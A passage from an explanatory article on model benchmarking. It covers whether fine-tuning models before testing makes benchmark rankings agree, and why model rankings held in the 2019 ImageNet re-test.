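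This agreement seems to reflect something the models already had before fine-tuning, rather than fine-tuning making them more alike. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text from 2025, which was too recent to be in its training data. For base models, the ranking on this measure before any fine-tuning agreed well with benchmark rankings after it, with an average τ of 0.78. For models already trained as assistants, τ was only 0.51.

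The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the first component rises with the amount of training computation. Such a wide range makes it easier for rankings to agree, and rankings of similar-sized models would probably agree less. The range can't explain why agreement increased after preparation, since the models were the same before and after.

The main objection to the method is that it measures a model's potential instead of its performance as people will use it. Suppose model A scores 70% as released and 85% after preparation, while model B scores 76% and 80%. A company that plans to fine-tune a model for its own work should prefer A, but a clinic that will use the model as released should prefer B if the benchmark resembles the clinic's work.

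Zhang and colleagues accept that both measurements have a use. They argue that potential is often the relevant one because companies tend to adapt models. They also argue that rankings of unprepared models are a poor guide because they differ even between benchmarks on the same subject. This is a good argument for someone choosing a base model to train further, but a much weaker one for someone who uses a commercial model unchanged, because the developer's preparation is part of the product. If that preparation improves performance on the target, removing its effect can make benchmarks more consistent with one another but worse at predicting the target.

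The method is also hard to apply to the leading commercial models because some providers don't easily allow fine-tuning. Many newer benchmarks don't come with training questions.

### Why the ImageNet ranking held

The best-known evidence that a ranking can survive a new test is the 2019 re-test of ImageNet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave crowd workers much the same instructions for checking the labels. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. In points, the relation was roughly

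$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2.$$

A model that scored 80% on the old images would score about 69% on the new ones, and a model that scored 60% would score about 46%. Chance could explain only about one percentage point of the drop. Researchers had tuned models on the old images for years. If this had inflated the scores, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old, but they gained slightly more.

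Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. When they used only the images that crowd workers most often matched to the label, average accuracy rose to 2 points above the original level.

They also give a simple model of how levels can fall while the order holds. Suppose each model has a single skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If a model classifies an image of difficulty t correctly with probability Φ(s − t), its accuracy is

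$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

Harder images raise μ and lower every model's accuracy, but a model with more skill still scores higher. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

The re-test had several features that comparisons of language models today lack. The old and new images tested the same task, while a benchmark and its target often require different abilities. The image models had mostly learned from the same ImageNet training set, so their preparation was similar, as in train-before-test. Their scores on the old images also ranged from 21% to 83%, which made most pairs easy to rank. The leaders were within half a point of one another, and their order changed on the new images, where the model that had been first came third and the one that had been fourth came first.

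Koyejo notes that the result doesn't extend to contamination, saturation or uneven training for the test. Contamination, for example, can rank one model above another that is equally skilled.
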